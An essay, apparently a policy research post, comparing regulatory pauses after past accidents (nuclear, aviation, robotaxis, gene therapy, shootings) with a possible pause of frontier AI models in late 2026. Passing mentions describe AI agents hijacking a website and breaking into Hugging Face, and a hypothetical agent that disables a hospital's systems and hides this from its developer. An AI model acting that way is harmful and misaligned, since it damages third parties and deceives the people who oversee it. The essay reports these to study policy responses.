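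The industry also began to police itself. Utility executives realised that a bad accident at one plant could ruin them all, and they wanted to keep the NRC out of their management. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards, inspects plants and rates them, so that executives with poor ratings are embarrassed in front of their peers. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, and shut the plant for two years. INPO pressed the utility's board into replacing its chief executive. INPO's pressure was more effective because the NRC could close plants.

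### Did the accident end reactor building?

American utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 from 1975 to 1978. The 1973 oil crisis raised fuel prices and interest rates and brought on a recession, so utilities had less money and their customers wanted less power than expected. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the accident, adds that the average time to build a plant had already grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve.

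Hultman and Koomey (2013), in an article also called *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In an earlier post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, they note that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to about 3%. From 1975 to 1984, utilities had 30% to 41% more capacity than they needed at peak times, compared with their normal target of 15% to 20%. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, making it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for a decade.

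The utilities' own explanations are similar. Utilities cancelled 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982, 52 of them before 1979. They cited lower demand forecasts for about half, trouble raising money for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 37. Many cancellations had several causes, so these figures can't show how much each cause mattered.

The accident's separate effect is easier to find in reactors that were half built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* presents a 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries, by two of the institute's researchers and a colleague. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports the study's finding that American reactors under construction in March 1979 and finished later had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. The costs leave out interest,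 so Pielke attributes the increase to redesigning and rebuilding plants to meet new rules.

Some of that increase would have happened anyway. The Cato Institute notes that costs had already risen by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities started in or after 1967 and finished before the accident. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident of their own. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticize the study for leaving out interest and allege that it used data selectively. The omission matters because interest is a large part of the cost of a delay.

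Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. But they start from the goal of 1,000 plants by the year 2000, which officials had abandoned by 1978. By then, the Department of Energy expected 500 at most and perhaps only 200.

The accident probably made unfinished reactors more expensive, led some utilities to abandon them, and made a recovery in orders less likely. Utilities still completed about 50 reactors that were under construction at the time. Cheap gas later gave them another reason not to order more. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* names cheap gas as a main reason why nobody began building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, though the association represents the industry and so has a motive to play down the accident.

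The nuclear industry was therefore weak when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Few companies were waiting to order a reactor, so few fought for the right to build one. AI companies are expanding as fast as they can get chips and electricity, and would fight a pause much harder.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. According to Walker, 31 workers soon died of radiation poisoning, and doctors found about 1,800 cases of thyroid cancer among children in the region during the 1990s. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths ranged from a few thousand to more than 100,000. Fallout crossed Europe, and the world learned of the accident two days later because workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation.

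Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted two binding conventions. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares past disasters with possible AI ones, attributes this speed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated body which already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union as a member. The conventions were mild, though. They require countries to warn others of an accident that might affect them, and they set up a system for assistance, but they don't close any reactors.

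National changes after Chernobyl were stronger but slower. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany's Social Democrats turned against nuclear power in 1986 but did not pass a phase-out law until 2002. The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's other three reactors by the end of 1987, and the last of them ran until 2000.

The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Japanese plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness. By May 2012, none of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident was running. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after Fukushima the government and local governors were reluctant to let them restart, so they all stopped without a general shutdown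 order. Withholding approval had also been enough to cause a halt in the United States in 1979.

Germany went further, although it is 9,000 kilometres from Fukushima. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government suspended the seven oldest reactors within days, and in June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. Germany already had a phase-out law from 2002, which Merkel had weakened only months before the accident, so politicians mostly had to return to an existing plan. The accident also came less than three weeks before an important state election. The Greens came second and went on to lead the new state government.

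Elsewhere, reactor construction continued after Fukushima. China froze new approvals but resumed them in 2012. In February of that year, the NRC approved two new reactors in Georgia, the first such approval since the 1970s. Internationally, the accident led only to a non-binding action plan.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from radiation | 0 | 31 | 0 |
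| Serious fallout in other countries | No | Yes | No |
| Main response at home | New licences paused for about ten months | Other reactors back within two years | Every reactor off by May 2012 |
| Main response abroad | Safety reviews and a Swedish referendum | Two conventions, Italy's exit | Germany's exit |

### Which differences mattered?

Deaths explain little of this pattern. The Soviet Union had the most deaths and gave up the least nuclear power, while Japan shut down all its reactors after an accident with no early radiation deaths. One obvious reason is that Soviet leaders did not have to win elections.

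Fear is a better explanation, and the psychologist Paul Slovic has explained why an accident can cause far more of it than its death toll would suggest. But fear did not always change policy. In an April 1979 poll, 46% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants, down from 69% two years earlier. In another poll, taken after Chernobyl, 78% opposed new plants, but 54% also opposed closing the existing ones, and the United States did not close them. By then utilities were not ordering new reactors, so there was little for the opposition to stop. Fear seems to have had the most effect on reactors that still needed permission to start.

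The harm Chernobyl did across borders helps explain the treaties that followed it. Three Mile Island exposed failings that the United States could fix alone, whereas Chernobyl showed that no country had a duty to warn its neighbours. The IAEA made a quick agreement possible but could not guarantee one, since it also existed in 1979 and 2011, when Three Mile Island and Fukushima led to no similar treaties. After Fukushima there may have been less left to agree on, because the notification and assistance conventions were already in force.

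The available substitutes affected how long a country could go without its reactors. American utilities had spare capacity and coal. Japan imported a great deal of gas and cut its electricity use, at considerable expense. Germany had coal, growing renewable power and connections to its neighbours' grids. China needed every kind of power station it could build, and France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, kept them. Because there were only three accidents and they differed in so many ways, nobody can say how much any one cause contributed.

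### Does AI have a substitute or a licensing body?

Most customers can use last year's AI model in place of a new one. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers could turn to older models or to a competitor's. A pause on new releases would therefore resemble the pause of 1979, which left the existing reactors running. Switching off the models that hospitals and businesses already use would be much harder.

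Electricity from coal is as useful as electricity from uranium, but AI companies and the government have no such substitute for frontier models, which people pay for because they can do things that older models can't. Officials who see AI as a race with China would also regard a pause as lost ground. Electricity customers can't easily switch to a foreign reactor, but if only American AI companies paused, some of their customers could switch to Chinese models that anyone can download, so the risk might move abroad.

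AI also has nothing quite like INPO. The accord of September 2026 asks each company to hire an outside auditor, but it doesn't set up a common inspector to compare them. The fear that led to INPO may be weaker in AI. A company might expect to gain customers from a rival's accident, at least until regulators punished the whole industry for it.

No international AI body matches the IAEA's combination of technical staff, treaty lawyers and broad membership. An early-notification rule would still be useful, since the public did not learn for months that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

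The largest difference between nuclear power in 1979 and AI today is in licensing. In 1979 the NRC could stop every new reactor by withholding its approval. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can't do the same, because American companies may legally release a model without its approval. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it has to act against that specific model and give its reasons.

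The MONITOR Act would change this by requiring prior approval. If it passed, an alarming accident without any deaths could be enough to pause new models for several months, since officials would only have to stop approving them. Under the SAFE AI Act, they would have to block models one at a time or invoke the bill's emergency powers.

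## When have regulators stopped a technology within days?

The pause after Three Mile Island mostly affected reactors that had not yet started. Stopping a product that people already use is usually harder, but American regulators have done it within hours of an accident that killed nobody, because they already had the legal power. They had the same power after an accident that killed 189 people and did not use it. Officials with standing authority can respond to a very small accident, but they still need a reason to expect another.

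### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply, and on this flight the sensor's reading was wrong.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the MAX, but instead it issued an emergency directive eight days later that reminded pilots how to regain control. Boeing started redesigning the software and delivered nearly 150 more planes over the next five months. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a redesign, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic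 majority's staff, calls the decision to let the MAX keep flying a gamble with the public's safety.

The decision was less reckless than those numbers suggest. The forecast covered about 30 years and a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Only a few hundred were flying at the time, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so by its own figures, another crash before then was unlikely. But the FAA had based those figures on 99 out of 100 pilots reacting correctly, even though a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. In February 2019 FAA officials described the crash to two senior congressmen as a "one-off".

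On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March, regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the model. The FAA said that evening that it still had no basis for grounding it.

The FAA changed its mind the next day, after a call from Boeing. The company showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, overlaid data from both flights, and the two planes had moved in much the same way. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the Ethiopian plane's wing flaps were up, and MCAS works only when they are. According to the House Transportation Committee, Bahrami walked to the acting administrator's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA issued the grounding order at 3 p.m.

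The law behind the order lets the FAA's administrator issue orders that take effect immediately in an air safety emergency. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) allowed planes already in the air to land but not to take off again. Airlines could challenge the order in court within 60 days. The FAA cited only "the possibility of a shared cause" and did not have to prove what had caused either crash. Officials say the new data convinced them, but much of the world had already grounded the plane, and nobody can tell how much that pressure contributed.

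The grounding lasted 20 months. To end it, Boeing and the airlines had to install new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each plane, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). Pilots also needed new training.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft.

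This time the agency used an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It must normally publish such a rule in draft and take comments, but the law lets it skip that step for good cause. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) justifies the order on the grounds that other planes of the same design probably had the same fault or would develop it. Nobody yet knew why the panel had come off. Investigators later blamed Boeing for not making sure that factory workers put back the bolts they had removed, and partly blamed the FAA's own weak inspections.

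On 24 January the FAA (2024) approved an inspection process, after studying data from 40 of the grounded planes. Each plane could fly again once it had passed. The agency also refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX until the company had fixed its quality control. It did not allow an increase until October 2025, long after the grounding had ended.

Eight minor injuries produced a faster order than 189 deaths partly because, after the crashes of 2018 and 2019, officials knew what had happened the last time they waited. The accident also happened over Oregon rather than Indonesia, and the remedy was much easier. The FAA estimated that the inspection would take at most eight hours per plane and cost at most $680 in labour, though airlines also lost money on cancelled flights. In 2018 a grounding would have meant waiting months for new software.

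### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to take cars off the road while the agency investigated two crashes, and the company agreed to halve its fleet, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*.

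On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The order gave two grounds, either of which was enough under the state's rules: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

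A law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators, and said technical problems had disrupted their attempts to show the whole video. But the company later admitted it had sent federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

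It is hard to know whether the DMV would have suspended the permits for the injury alone. It waited 11 days after seeing the full video, which suggests that nobody thought the cars had to stop immediately. The missing information probably mattered a lot, because a regulator that relies on a company's own recordings can't supervise that company without trusting it.

The suspension was formally temporary, but the order had no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime, and it could get the permits back only by satisfying the DMV that it had corrected the problems. It could still test cars with a safety driver, and Waymo, its main competitor, could keep operating as before. *Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Return to the Bay Area* (Hope, 2024) reports that Cruise returned in September 2024 with a few human-driven cars.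 GM stopped funding robotaxis that December, and Cruise never again carried passengers in driverless cars in California. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that the business had lost more than $10 billion since 2016, and GM attributed its decision to the cost of the business and the competition.

### Pauses in biology

Biologists once paused certain experiments without any legal power to enforce the pause. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal Science about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off some of this work because, for example, bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people, although nobody had yet fallen ill. Berg had postponed an experiment of this kind in 1971 after other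 scientists objected. As far as anyone knows, laboratories respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments worked partly because few laboratories could do them and nobody was yet making money from them. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists should settle such questions early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field. Company researchers already dominate frontier AI.

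The FDA already regulated gene therapy when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a fairly mild form of an inherited liver disorder, volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In September 1999 doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later. The university stopped the trial at once. In January 2000 the FDA used a power dating from the drug law of 1962 to put all other human trials at the university's gene-therapy institute on "clinical hold". They could not continue until researchers had fixed the problems the FDA had found.

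The death itself stopped only one trial. Regulators imposed the wider hold four months later, after inspectors found that the researchers had broken their own rules on who could take part and had not properly reported earlier patients' side effects. The university ended human trials at the institute that May. Reporting was poor beyond Pennsylvania too. Researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

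The FDA later stopped many more trials, although no patient had died. In 2002 a child in a French gene-therapy trial developed leukaemia, and the agency put three similar American trials on hold. In January 2003, after a second child in the French trial developed leukaemia, the agency stopped nearly 30 trials. This resembles the FAA's response to the two MAX crashes, except that the FDA had taken a small step after the first case.

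In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause. This followed several lapses in government laboratories, none of which made anyone ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom in Maryland.

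None of the lapses had involved an experiment of this kind. But scientists had been arguing about these experiments since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. Flu researchers had also voluntarily paused similar work for a year. The accidents gave critics a chance to get a restriction they already wanted. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when officials adopted a new review process, though NIH let about half of the affected projects resume earlier. President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared.

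The White House could act in 2014 because the government paid for the research. The government has much less of this influence over frontier AI, since companies pay for their own training runs. It could stop buying their products, but they would still have other customers.

### Which of the same conditions did AI have in late 2026?

| Event | Harm | Power used | Time before the order | How long it lasted |
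|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash, 2018 | 189 deaths | None, though the FAA could have grounded the plane | No grounding | No grounding |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, 2019 | 157 deaths | Emergency order | 3 days | 20 months |
| Door plug, 2024 | 8 minor injuries | Airworthiness directive | Within hours | 18 days, then plane by plane |
| Cruise accident, 2023 | 1 serious injury | Suspension of permits | 22 days | Cruise never resumed driverless service |
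| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | None, a voluntary request | No accident | About 7 months |
| Gelsinger's death, 1999 | 1 death | Clinical hold | 4 months for the other trials | The institute gave up human trials |
| Laboratory lapses, 2014 | None | Control of grants | About 4 months | 3 years |

Only the FAA acted within days. The other regulators took weeks or months, which is still much less time than most of the new laws took after the drug disasters. Officials acted in most of these cases, but a list of every accident after which a regulator had the power to stop a product would include many more like Lion Air, where the regulator didn't use that power. Standing authority therefore makes a suspension possible but not automatic.

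In nearly all of these cases it was clear who could give the order. For AI, the closest American equivalent in December 2026 was the export-control letter that the Commerce Department had sent to Anthropic in June. It worked as fast as an FAA order but covered only foreigners, so a company that checked its users' identities could obey it and keep serving American customers. Congress had not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, and the SI Force didn't fill this gap either. The European Commission already had a suitable power in its own market. California's law on frontier models relies on fines and doesn't require a permit that an official could suspend, as the state's rules for driverless cars do.

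Regulators also knew exactly what they were stopping, whether it was 171 planes or one company's taxis. The same is true of most frontier models, which run on their developers' computers, so the developer can switch one off for everybody. The ministries in three countries that blocked Grok also had a single named product to block. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and officials may not know about prototypes like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

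All of the orders were reversible, which made them easier to give. An official who grounds a plane by mistake can let it fly again a week later. A suspended AI model is technically just as easy to restore, but deciding when to restore it is much harder. The FAA could clear a MAX 9 once its door plugs matched an approved design, but frontier models have no approved design, and experts don't agree on a test that would show one to be safe. Anthropic promised in June to have its future models tested, but that didn't establish whether the two suspended ones were safe. Officials who can't say what would end a suspension may hesitate to begin one, or may end it as soon as customers complain.

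An accident was much harder to treat as bad luck when a similar one had happened before. By late 2026, AI had several such precedents, including an agent's break-in at Hugging Face. If another agent broke into a hospital's systems, officials could hardly call it a one-off. They might still call a different kind of incident a one-off, such as a disease outbreak that someone caused with an AI model's help, because it would be the first of its kind.

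AI therefore met most of these conditions at least partly, but the United States most clearly lacked a dependable legal power to suspend a model. If Congress created one, regulators might suspend a single model after a break-in that injured nobody, especially if the company had hidden something.

A halt to all frontier models would need more than that. The FAA grounded the MAX but not Boeing's other planes, and California suspended Cruise but not Waymo. The FDA stopped nearly 30 trials at once in 2003 because they all used the same kind of virus to alter patients' blood stem cells. An AI accident would be most likely to lead to a similarly broad order if investigators traced it to a weakness that every company's models share. Anthropic argued that safeguards have such a shared weakness when it objected to its own suspension, but after a serious accident, officials could use the same argument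 to suspend every company's models.

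## Do more deaths and more news coverage make action likelier?

Studies of hundreds or thousands of events suggest that more deaths make officials more likely to act, but that the effect is surprisingly weak, and that the kind of disaster and the amount of competing news can easily outweigh it. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after 189 people died and grounded 171 planes after an accident that killed nobody, but pairs of events like this differ in too many other ways to show whether death tolls matter in general.

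### Disasters that had to compete with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a boy shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims nothing. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a similar storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money.

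*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this pair was typical. It checked which of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 appeared on the networks' evening news and which received American relief. About a tenth made the news and a fifth got relief.

The worst disasters tend to get both coverage and relief, so comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would prove little. The economists needed something that changes coverage but is unrelated to how badly people need relief. They used the Olympic Games, whose dates have nothing to do with when disasters strike, and "news pressure", the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories. News pressure averaged just under 8 minutes and reached 16.5 on the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial. Disasters that struck during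 the Olympics or in busy news periods were no milder than others, but they were less likely to appear on television and less likely to get relief.

A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one at an ordinary time to have the same chance of relief. The gap between the busiest and the quietest news periods was larger, and the arithmetic also shows how little deaths counted. In the model, a tenfold rise in deaths added about 10 percentage points to the chance of relief (0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of deaths). Each extra minute of news pressure took away 0.78 points, and the busiest and quietest periods were 9.77 minutes apart. The number of deaths therefore had to be higher by a factor of

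exp(0.0078 × 9.77 / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

to make up the difference. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 deaths to 100 helped as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

The kind of disaster made far more difference to coverage. The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people to get the same expected coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one. That number is much less precise than it looks, because the data include only 38 food shortages, but the gap is clearly enormous. An African disaster needed about 45 times as many deaths as a European one of the same type to get the same expected coverage.

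News coverage mattered most when the decision to give relief was borderline. It raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points for the average disaster, but by an estimated 70 points or so, with a wide margin of error, for disasters that made the news only because little else was happening. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received relief regardless of coverage.

These biases persist even though three big networks no longer dominate American news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of a disaster was strongly related to the number of deaths, but it still favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods and droughts.

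Disaster relief is easy for a government to give, though. An ambassador alone could declare a disaster, the initial sum was at most $25,000 for most of the period, and no industry lobbied against it. Eisensee and Strömberg think that news probably affects domestic policy in similar ways, but they did not test this. Their result applies best to a suspension under standing authority, where an official can also act alone, and less well to licensing, which has to get through Congress. Still, an AI accident in the same week as a war or a presidential election would probably need to be several times deadlier than one in a quiet week to get the same attention.

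### Why earthquakes change more laws than hurricanes

Birkland's *After Disaster* examines why some disasters hold a legislature's attention. In his model, attention depends on news coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spreads, how many groups speak up, and how they talk about existing policy. The model explained earthquakes better than hurricanes. According to the University at Albany's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, an earthquake creates much more pressure than an equally damaging hurricane to prevent the next disaster.

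The laws listed in Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, correspond poorly to death tolls. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 killed about 3,000 people, but the city's boosters played down the danger, and the main lasting result Birkland records is a scientific society. In 1933 an earthquake at Long Beach killed about 120. It wrecked many schools a few hours after the pupils had gone home, and within a month California passed a law on school construction. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 killed about 65 people and led to four state laws in four years. California also passed two laws in response to an earthquake in Mexico City.

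Speaking in April 2005, four months before Hurricane Katrina, Birkland could find only one hurricane with comparable influence on state policy, Andrew in 1992, which also killed about 65 people. He gives several reasons why earthquakes have more influence. They come without warning, so people dread them more. Engineers can also make buildings safer against earthquakes, whereas protection from hurricanes often means telling landowners where they can't build. Above all, after the Alaska earthquake of 1964 prompted the first ideas for a national earthquake programme, a large community of scientists and engineers pressed for one. Congress created it in 1977, but did not create a programme for windstorms until 2004.

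He also looked at what witnesses talked about in Congress. When discussing a particular earthquake, they talked mainly about disaster relief, but otherwise they concentrated on the national earthquake programme, which is about prevention. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about relief whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane. So legislators can give a disaster a lot of attention but direct it to compensation. Hearings after an AI accident might similarly be about who compensates the victims, unless people who want licensing bring a bill.

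AI resembles earthquakes more than hurricanes in this respect, because it has a sizeable community of safety researchers and Congress already has several draft bills to choose from. But a halt would be a much heavier demand on AI companies than stronger school buildings were on the construction industry, whose existence was not threatened.

### What an accident seems to reveal

Television covers volcanoes more readily than hunger partly because they make better pictures. Paul Slovic's research shows that the public also has its own reasons for not judging risk by the number of deaths. In one study he describes in *Perception of risk* (1987), members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both groups ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings closely followed the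 number of people each hazard killed in a year.

When Slovic and his colleagues asked ordinary people for estimates, most things on the list were expected to kill more people in an average year than nuclear power. People were therefore judging its risk by something other than the annual death toll, and overestimating that toll doesn't explain their judgment.

Slovic's group then had people rate a longer list of 81 hazards on many qualities, and two qualities accounted for most of the variation. The first, dread, is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic and its risks seem unfairly shared. The second, unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread predicted better than unfamiliarity how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard.

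In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic and two colleagues applied this to single accidents. Risk analysts had been estimating an accident's impact on society as N^α, where N is the number of deaths. If α is 1, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Most analysts set α higher, because large accidents seem to upset society more. If α is 1.5, the single accident counts ten times as much as the hundred small ones combined.

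Slovic and his colleagues argued that no function of the number of deaths could capture an accident's effect on society, because people also treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. A train crash can kill dozens without changing what people believe about trains, but a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that the people in charge don't understand what they are running. Three Mile Island frightened Americans in roughly this way, though it killed no one.

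When a fraudster uses AI to clone a voice, the public learns that criminals have a new tool. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers and hid this from its developer, the public would have reason to expect worse from the next model, even if every patient survived. I expect the hospital case would produce more demand for a halt, although Slovic's surveys can't prove it because they measured what people wanted from government, which they often don't get.

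### Four massacres and one missing law

Mass shootings show how large that gap can be. The tolls below leave out the gunmen.

| Shooting | Deaths | National response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunblane, Scotland, March 1996 | 17 | Ban on most handguns | 11 months |
| Port Arthur, Australia, April 1996 | 35 | Agreement to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | 12 days |
| Sandy Hook, United States, December 2012 | 26 at the school | No federal gun-control statute | None |
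| Christchurch, New Zealand, March 2019 | 51 | Ban on most semi-automatic weapons | 26 days |

Sandy Hook falls in the middle of the range for deaths, but it had as much visibility as any shooting could. Twenty of the victims were six or seven years old. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers. In April 2013, 54 of 100 senators voted for a proposal to expand the checks, but it failed because Senate rules required 60 votes.

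New Zealand has one legislative chamber, which passed its ban by 119 votes to 1. In Britain both main parties wanted tighter handgun laws after Dunblane, and the Labour government elected in 1997 extended the ban to the remaining handguns. Rules explain less in Australia, where the prime minister, John Howard, needed every state to agree and many of his own rural supporters were furious. But he had won a landslide eight weeks before the massacre, and he could threaten a referendum to take the power from the states.

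Australia's agreement on gun laws, reached twelve days after the Port Arthur massacre, also followed years of failure. After two massacres in Melbourne in 1987, national and state leaders met to discuss gun laws and could not agree. The premier of New South Wales predicted that nothing would happen until there was a massacre in Tasmania, which was one of the states that had resisted and is where the Port Arthur massacre later took place.

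American gun owners were better organised than those in the other three countries. The National Rifle Association had millions of members, many of whom would vote against a politician over gun control alone, while most supporters of background checks had other priorities. A large AI company has fewer loyal voters than the NRA, but it has more money, and its allies can warn that China will benefit from any restriction. An AI licensing bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate, unless senators change that rule.

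Sympathy for the victims explains less here than it did for chatbot laws. Few victims could be more sympathetic than those at Sandy Hook. The dead in Christchurch were Muslim worshippers from a small minority, many of them immigrants, and New Zealand acted within weeks. The victims' identity may matter more earlier, when editors and officials decide whether a disaster deserves attention. The Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *The Politics of Disaster Coverage* argues that the mainstream American media neglected Puerto Rico after the 2017 hurricane partly because of the island's colonial status. For most of a year, politicians were responding, or failing to respond, to an official toll of 64. Researchers commissioned by the island's government then estimated 2,975 deaths, more than forty times as many.

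*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, compares states that had a mass shooting with all the others, using a collection of more than 20,000 firearm bills. State legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting, Poliquin reports. Public mass shootings caused 940 of the 856,897 American firearm deaths that the paper counts between 1989 and 2014. Per death, they had about 66 times the effect of other gun murders, according to Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*.

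Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting raised the number of laws loosening gun restrictions by 75% in the version of the study that Quartz covered. The researchers found no significant effect on the laws passed where Democrats were in control. More bills therefore did not mean stricter laws. The deaths drew attention to gun policy, and the party in power then acted on its existing beliefs. An AI disaster could likewise lead a government that favours the industry to buy more defensive AI and remove rules that slow it down.

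In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people at a concert, more than died in any shooting in the table. He used bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Congress passed no law in response. The Justice Department instead banned bump stocks by reinterpreting an old law on machine guns, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2024. If officials stretched export controls to stop an AI model after an accident, a court could overturn that too, though probably only after the model had been off for some time.

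Congress passed a modest gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Fewer people died than at Sandy Hook in 2012, and the victims were again mostly young children, but the politics had changed. The NRA was weaker after years of scandal and lawsuits, and campaigners had built national organisations since then. In the UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin had predicted that better-organised advocates would promote specific policies after each new shooting. The bill was also mild enough for 15 Republican senators to support it.

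### The disasters that changed nothing

Anyone who looks up disasters that changed the law will miss most of those that didn't. This can badly distort an estimate of how large an AI accident would have to be to change the law.

Suppose 200 industrial accidents each kill about 50 people, and ten of them lead to a new law. An accident of that size then has a 5% chance of leading to a new law. But if historians write only about those ten, readers will conclude that 50 deaths are enough. To estimate the chance correctly, readers also need to know how many accidents of that size didn't lead to a law.

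Ten of the twelve entries in AI Impacts' list of warning signs have a fairly clear policy result. The exceptions are extreme weather and the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19. The list was never meant to be a random sample, so it can't show how often warning signs lead to policy. The drug disasters aren't a random sample either. The elixir of 1937 is famous because of the law that followed, and few people remember the drugs that had harmed patients before it.

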